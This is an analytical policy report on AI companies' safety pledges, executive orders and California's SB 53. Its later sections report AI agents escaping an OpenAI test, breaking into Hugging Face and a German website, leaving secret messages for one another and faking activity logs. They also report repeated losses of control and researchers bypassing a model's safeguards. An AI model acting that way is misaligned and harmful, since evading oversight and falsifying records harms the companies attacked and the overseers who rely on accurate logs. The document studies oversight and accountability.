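Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and no company met all three indicators. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All 16 companies had described what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since customers want to know.

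A company can also earn a point on this scale by doing very little. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported after one year that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for finding flaws, but their programs excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the commitment was worded so loosely that even these programs arguably complied.

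### What the scores can't show

Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, this study counts a lack of disclosure as failure, although only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done. This makes the 17% for weight security especially hard to interpret. A developer may have good reason to hide how it protects its models, and some of the companies that scored zero largely don't develop models.

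Other features of the method raise the scores. Eight companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Leaving those marks out would lower the overall average to about 49%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

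The biggest problem in judging the commitments' effect is that nobody scored the companies before they signed. If OpenAI already met 25 indicators in June 2023, its score of 83% would represent no change. The study may also count some earlier actions as fulfillment, because its automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023. A program launched that spring could earn a point for a promise the company made in July.

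The different signing dates don't solve this problem. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight less than 45%, but the first group's extra time may not explain the gap, because both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices simply fitted the commitments better. Apple had only five months, so its low score is a poor guide to what it did later.

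An evaluator could still reconstruct part of the missing baseline by applying the same 30 questions to archived documents from before July 2023 and to similar companies that never signed.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a date and a definite product. The table covers the 16 original signatories.

| Safety framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
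| Published after the summit, by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (in draft) |
| None for severe risks | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The table draws on two lists by METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains the two partial cases in the last row. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

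Thirteen of the original signatories had no framework when they signed, and seven of them (54%) had produced one by March 2025. The pledge led to at most seven new frameworks in this group by then, since some of these signatories might have published one anyway.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the February 10 deadline. It judged that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfill every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, although Meta had published a framework and xAI had published a draft.

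Most of the companies that missed the deadline never published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by November 2025 still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every published framework the following year and still found only 12 developers with one. xAI, the clearest latecomer, issued a draft on the day of the deadline and a revised version in August 2025, with 34 material changes and no published account of them.

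### Whether the promises caused the frameworks

The timing suggests the Seoul deadline made a difference. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Since METR had already counted 12 by March, most of them must have appeared within about three months, around the deadline. All 12 publishers had also signed the commitments. Companies willing to publish may have been more likely to sign, but that wouldn't explain why so many published at the same time.

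For the leading developers, however, the pledge mostly described what they already did. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the summit, perhaps because of it. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which announced the Seoul commitments, the UK government said companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". In the same announcement, OpenAI's representative mentioned the framework the company had adopted the year before.

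Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and credits its example for this. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and Google DeepMind took eight months. But if rivals were copying one another before any government asked them to, some of the later frameworks might have appeared even without the Seoul commitments.

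There is much less evidence that the frameworks changed how companies test and release models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. Companies have also been slow to give outsiders the access they promised. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

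The best evidence of a change in practice comes from Anthropic, which says its framework led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had made these safeguards a condition for releasing more capable models, and it activated them in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, and it concerns a promise the company made eight months before the Seoul summit, so it is stronger evidence that a company can bind itself than that government-brokered pledges work.

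The pledges may have had more influence through legislation. California, New York and the EU have all since built rules around published frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for those rules. Legislators could more easily require a document that a dozen companies had already shown they could write. But the first three frameworks would have been available to copy even without the Seoul pledges. When the White House commitments were new, Ee and O’Brien thought they could become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. They may have been both in California, making a disclosure law easier to pass and giving companies a ready alternative to stricter duties.

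### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of dangerous capability. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of Anthropic's safety plans are now public goals that it describes as nonbinding and will grade itself on.

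Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies were inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, it had hoped that governments would act as the risks grew, but US politics had turned toward competitiveness. Third, it doubted that one company could meet the highest safety levels alone, citing a RAND report that describes defense against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

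An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to commit unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

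Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and a pause by one company might achieve little if the others carried on. But a promise to pause only matters when pausing is expensive. By Anthropic's account, it put the safeguards required so far in place at reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where it expected them to cost much more. So nobody can know whether the old promise would have made it pause. The new policy does require Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

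The change may also conflict with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed. They allow companies to change their approach to meeting the agreed outcomes if they give reasons, and Anthropic gave its reasons at length. However, one of those outcomes includes not developing a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. A critic could argue that Anthropic was allowed to change how it kept that promise but not to abandon it, and no institution is responsible for deciding whether that is right.

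### How common the retreat has been

Anthropic's decision was unusually visible. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, such as by doubling its recent rate. It later deleted the doubling example, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

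Companies often didn't tell readers about such changes. When developers published accounts of their revisions, they didn't clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and they didn't cover 30% even in general terms. They didn't clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened their commitments, compared with 52% of the improvements. Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 didn't clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

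These percentages depend on many close judgments. Zhu designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. The only other coders were AI models, and their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The rules also count a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share of weakenings falls to 70%, so the general trend toward weaker commitments seems secure, though the study covers only what companies promised.

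The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The Future of Life Institute found that these three companies and Meta had weakened their promises to pause, and that all four had gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

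The grades are the opinions of a panel of experts, and the institute campaigns for stricter AI policy. Still, the best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, was a D+. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety. Companies have gone further in telling the public about their models than in accepting limits on what they build.

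### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Better data exist for an older case of self-regulation, in the US chemical industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association responded by launching Responsible Care in the late 1980s. Every member had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its first decade, the program had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

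Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Since 1987, US law had required many factories to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox had figures for both members and nonmembers of the association from before the program began. They weighted the releases by each chemical's toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry.

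Members tended to pollute more than comparable companies to begin with. King and Lenox found no evidence that the program made them improve faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly than nonmembers. Pollution was falling across the industry, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the program look like a success. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can gain the reputation of membership while leaving the work to others.

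Selection bias probably runs in the opposite direction for AI. Heavy polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care, but the first companies to sign the White House commitments seem to have been those already closest to meeting them. Comparing signatories with other AI companies would therefore tend to make the commitments look more effective than they were.

Later research on Responsible Care was more mixed. In 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that participating plants' toxic air pollution rose by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the program. But in a separate study they found that participation reduced industrial accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbors. An AI developer similarly has its own reasons to keep a promise to protect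 its models from theft, but if it keeps a promise to pause, it bears most of the burden and other people get most of the benefit.

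## Whether executive orders changed what developers do

An executive order usually affects a private developer through an agency that uses an existing legal power, sets conditions on government purchases or asks the company to cooperate.

The government can use contracts to change what a developer does only if the developer wants the business enough to accept the terms. In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused its terms, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The prospect of losing government business had not persuaded Anthropic to accept them.

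### What developers had to report under order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave instructions to more than twenty federal agencies and, as Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* points out, applied only secondarily to private companies. The main duty on developers was in section 4.2 of the White House text, which told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were building the largest models or intended to. The companies had to cover:

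- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and computing power of each cluster. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

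The order made the reports compulsory by relying on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defense. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, a developer had to report the results of "any" red-team tests it had conducted on certain dangers, including biological weapons. Section 4.2 did not expressly require a company to run such tests.

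The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also administers export controls. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) states that the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. It issued the survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this a "pilot survey", but a pilot survey can also be mandatory. The act protects the answers as confidential, so these documents show that the bureau collected information, but not what any developer told it.

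In September 2024, the bureau proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies above the thresholds would report what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* records the rule only as a proposal. President Trump revoked order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the quarterly reports never began.

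### What the implementation trackers counted

Researchers at Stanford University tracked 150 requirements that the order placed on agencies and other federal bodies, using public information to judge whether each had been carried out. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* describes their tracker. After 90 days, the White House announced that agencies had met every deadline so far, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). The Stanford team praised the government for publishing much more about its progress than it had under earlier AI orders, whose implementation Stanford HAI (2024) calls "inconsistent and poorly disclosed".

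That criticism came from a December 2022 study of earlier AI orders and legislation. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho could confirm that agencies had carried out a requirement in fewer than 40% of cases. The true share may be higher, because agencies may have completed others without telling anyone. The team last updated the status of order 14110's requirements in June 2024 and closed the tracker after the revocation.

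These studies measure whether agencies obeyed the president. A developer's conduct is a separate matter, as three of the order's tasks illustrate.

| Task in order 14110 | When the agency has finished | When a developer has changed its practice |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports on the largest models | The Commerce Department collects the reports | It tests or secures a model differently because officials will read about it |
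| Write guidelines for red-team tests | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes them | It runs a test it would otherwise have skipped |
| Build tools to test models for nuclear, biological and similar threats | The Energy Department has working tools | It fixes or delays a model because of the results |

Agencies could have completed 149 of the 150 requirements without collecting any reports from developers, and all 150 without any developer changing how it tested its models.

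### What the revocation can show

Revoking an order can help show whether developers' behavior depended on it. After the revocation, compulsory reporting stopped, but developers kept running red-team tests and using safety frameworks. At least one also kept working with government testers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) describes "nearly two years" of work with the US government on testing models before release, so that work must have begun before the revocation and continued after it.

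One explanation is that the order never affected these practices. Anthropic had published its safety framework the month before Biden signed the order, and seven companies had already promised the White House that they would red-team their models. Another explanation is that the order got them started. Developers may have hired people to answer the government's questions and set up tests to have something to report, then continued because it took little extra work.

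Both explanations predict that little would change after January 2025, so developers' behavior after the revocation can't show which is right. But if the order made testing a habit, developers should have started testing more after October 2023 than their earlier trend would suggest, with the largest increases at companies that had tested little before. If the order never mattered, there should be no such increase. An evaluator would therefore learn more by comparing model reports from the two years before the order with those from 2024 than by studying anything developers did after the revocation.

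The comparison has another weakness, because developers still faced pressure after the order ended. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect five months later, so a developer might have kept its testing program in early 2025 because it expected to need one. The leading companies made their main testing commitments before the order, though, so for them the dates still support the first explanation.

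The revocation probably had more effect on what the government knew than on what developers did. The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that any state law required OpenAI to report the incident, and they describe reporting as "almost entirely voluntary". But order 14110 specifically listed tests of whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Under the proposed quarterly rule, OpenAI would probably have had to give the bureau the results of such a test, though confidentially and perhaps months later.

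### Testing agreements with the government

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept it working with developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements that let the government evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that the administration disclosed neither the terms of the agreements nor how it would respond to a bad result.

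When a developer gives officials an unreleased model, its behavior has visibly changed. Executive Order 14110 contributed to this change by directing NIST to develop ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, but it didn't require any company to sign an agreement to share models.

It is harder to show that the tests affect releases. Before launching its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations look for ways around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total effort, including Anthropic's own, at thousands of hours. Better evidence would be a developer postponing a release or adding a safeguard because of what government testers found.

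### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, targeted state governments. Its power over them is limited because, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes, state AI laws generally remain in force unless Congress preempts them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July.

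The Justice Department followed up on the order by joining the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The prospect of federal help may have made xAI more willing to sue, but the company had its own reasons to oppose the law. No developer has publicly attributed a change in its safety testing to the order. The order may still affect developers indirectly if it discourages state legislators from passing new laws, but an evaluator would have to look for that effect in state legislatures.

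### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers the most capable models more directly. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had wanted 14. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory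 licensing or approval of new models.

Ten days later, the government took a model off the market by other means. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

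This effect is unusually easy to attribute to the letter. Anthropic had just put the models on sale, and it withdrew them within hours of receiving the letter, though it publicly disagreed with the decision. It restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended. Without the letter, Anthropic would almost certainly have kept selling access to Fable 5.

Whether the change made anyone safer is less clear. The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. A senior administration official instead blamed the export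 controls on the company's unwillingness to address the government's concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The Commerce Department based the letter on an export-control statute and its regulations, not on order 14409. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export controls as unprecedented. In three earlier advisory opinions, the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated remote use of software as outside its control unless the user received the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about Fable 5, whose users send a question and receive an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23. The letter worked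 despite its weak legal argument because Anthropic had to decide whether to comply long before a court could rule.

### OpenAI's limited release and the unpublished framework

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request" and did not want such a process to become the long-term default. It made the model generally available in July.

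OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the request changed the release, because the company gave its reason at the time. However, OpenAI might have chosen a cautious launch anyway, as Anthropic did in April when it released an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners, before either the order or the letter. The request also came while OpenAI's main rival had its best model offline on the government's instructions. OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether it complied because of the voluntary process in order 14409 or because it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the Commerce Department.

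Officials finished the voluntary framework by August 3 and presented it to companies the next day. The companies that attended agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check.

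The secrecy also makes the framework's effect hard to measure. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way. If so, it may have added little. Outsiders don't know which models it covers, so they can't tell whether a developer gave the government access to a model for 30 days, for three days, or not at all. If developers published the dates when government testers received and returned each model, an evaluator could at least compare releases before and after August 2026.

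## California's frontier AI law in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and disputes over both of its main duties followed within months. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own safety framework. In July, the Hugging Face incident led to a dispute over which events a developer must report. Neither dispute is known to have led to a penalty under the act, but the second led to a lawsuit under older laws.

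### The frameworks before the law took effect

SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the law's initial strength depended on what those frameworks contained. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

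The 12 frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would still have scored only 52% overall. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and most named no level of capability at which the company would pause development. Companies also rarely described a systematic search for risks that nobody had thought of yet.

The researchers graded only what companies wrote in their frameworks, but under SB 53 that wording determines most of what the Attorney General can enforce. Even the highest-scoring company had promised little or nothing on many of the criteria.

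The scores also provide a baseline, which the White House commitments lacked. Researchers could apply the same criteria in 2027 to see how much the texts had improved. Attributing any improvement to SB 53 would be harder, because the EU's code of practice calls for similar documents from many of the same companies.

### Frameworks written for the law

The leading American developers had already published frameworks when Newsom signed SB 53, so the act could change what their frameworks contained but not whether they existed. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

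In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, a new document for SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI models, and loss of control over them. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later, it removed that policy's promise to pause.

The two documents may have different legal force. Anthropic could argue that SB 53 binds it only to the compliance framework, leaving it free to change its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. But the act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policy arguably fits that definition too. No court has decided the question.

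A company has a legitimate reason to separate the two. Its lawyers will want cautious wording in a document that the state can enforce, while its safety staff may want to publish goals that the company could miss. But the most demanding promises may then fall outside SB 53. Anyone checking whether the act has strengthened a developer's commitments should therefore compare the old framework with the new legal document and look for commitments that are missing from the new one.

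### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on the Seoul promises, then alleged that the release violated the framework and therefore SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

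The framework called for extra safeguards on models at this level, to stop them from deceiving their operators, sabotaging their operators' work or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said that this model lacked such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

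The two sides disagreed about what a sentence in the framework meant and about what the model could do. Anyone can form a view on the sentence because the framework is public. A real benefit of publication is that it let a small nonprofit make a specific accusation within days of the release. To judge what the model could do, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI, which acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was using proxies.

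The complaint does not appear to have led to any public finding, fine or lawsuit. The Attorney General may have thought OpenAI's reading was reasonable, or may never have examined it. OpenAI's interpretation of its own document stood, so other developers could reasonably conclude that ambiguous wording protects them. SB 53 gives nobody in the state government the power to issue a binding interpretation to the contrary.

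Fixing the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex in response to this complaint would not necessarily have prevented the Hugging Face incident in July, because the agents in that incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. A ruling in February might have forced OpenAI to decide when its safeguards against deceptive models applied, but there is no evidence of what OpenAI would have decided.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

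In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of four definitions of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois copied the definitions word for word. The table pairs each definition with a hypothetical event that falls just outside it.

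| Critical safety incident | Invented event that a developer need not report under it |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, resulting in death or bodily injury | Spies copy the weights of the world's most capable model, and nobody has been hurt yet |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | A model's cyberattack does $900 million in damage and injures nobody |
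| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Agents take over a hospital's computers, and the staff manage to keep every patient safe |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model fakes its activity logs, but the incident doesn't show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely |

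In July, Arnold and Llerena tested the Hugging Face incident against these definitions. They found that it did not meet the first three, because each requires actual harm and the incident caused no injuries and little financial damage.

Nobody has reported that the agents took a model's weights. The Attorney General alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, which could conceivably have given them access to weights. Even if they had accessed the weights, OpenAI would have had to report it under this definition only if the access led to an injury. The state might therefore learn of a stolen model only after someone had used it to hurt people.

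**Catastrophic harm.** The act's definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, and the incident meets only the first. That part covers what the model does, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and, in the words of a California State Assembly bill analysis, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". That is a fair description of what the agents did. The second part requires a single incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This incident involved five datasets and fell far below that threshold.

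The act's definition of loss of control seems closest to the incident, but it also requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If nobody was physically hurt, this part of the act did not require OpenAI to report any of those cases.

**Deception.** The fourth definition is the only one that doesn't require harm, but an incident has to meet three other conditions. One is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence has since become stronger. In late August, the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. The agents had left secret messages for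 one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. The incident probably meets this condition too, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. If the law exempted everything that happens during testing, it would exclude this incident and most of OpenAI's other known losses of control.

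The last and hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the damage fell far short of the mass injuries or billion-dollar losses in the statute, and because almost every improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat. A court could agree with them, but it could also accept the reasonable case that the deception met the condition. The condition concerns risk rather than harm, and when hundreds of agents cooperate in an attack while falsifying their logs, we learn something new about whether a developer could contain a more capable model.

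A developer is the first to face this uncertainty, because it has to decide whether to report. It may not know for months whether a model deceived it or what the episode implies about future risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that a reporting law is supposed to produce that information, so requiring it before the first report makes little sense.

### The state's response

The Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". This was before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about faked logs, which bear directly on the deception definition. The office had not publicly changed its view by September 9, when Mission Local reported the office's reply that legislators hadn't meant the act to cover every such breach.

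That limit is sensible, because a state office with a small staff gains nothing from a report about every stolen password. But the Hugging Face incident was not routine, and a law could cover more than events with casualties without requiring companies to report everything. For example, it could require a short report whenever an AI agent enters another organization's systems without permission. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a light report for a broad range of incidents, and keeping the narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

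At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. That helps explain her remark that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If companies have few or no events to report, a state office that receives no reports can't tell which companies are obeying the law and which are ignoring it.

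The state might not have learned much from a report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a report covers the nature and date of the incident and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers on July 21. OpenAI had 15 days to file, so it could have reported after the public already knew the basic facts.

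A broader reporting duty would have mattered more for the events before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident nobody had disclosed. If SB 53 had required a report within 15 days of discovering such events, the state might have had warning weeks before the attack, provided OpenAI understood in time what it was seeing. SB 53 also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test, so an early warning would have helped only if officials had persuaded OpenAI to act or passed the information to someone who could force it to.

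The most detailed public account of the incident came from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which no law required. Under limits set by OpenAI, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective or how well it had responded. Their findings include a good deal about what the agents did but very little about what OpenAI's managers knew.

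In its August 26 report, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening access to the internet and adding monitoring. If it has done so, this is the clearest change in a developer's safety practice in California during SB 53's first year. The most likely cause is the incident and the publicity that followed. State officials had already said the act's reporting duty didn't apply.

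### California v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. He was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

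The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a harm to rights that a whole community shares.

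A breach of SB 53 could still count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the news accounts of the lawsuit describe claims of deception and nuisance, not a claim that OpenAI broke SB 53.

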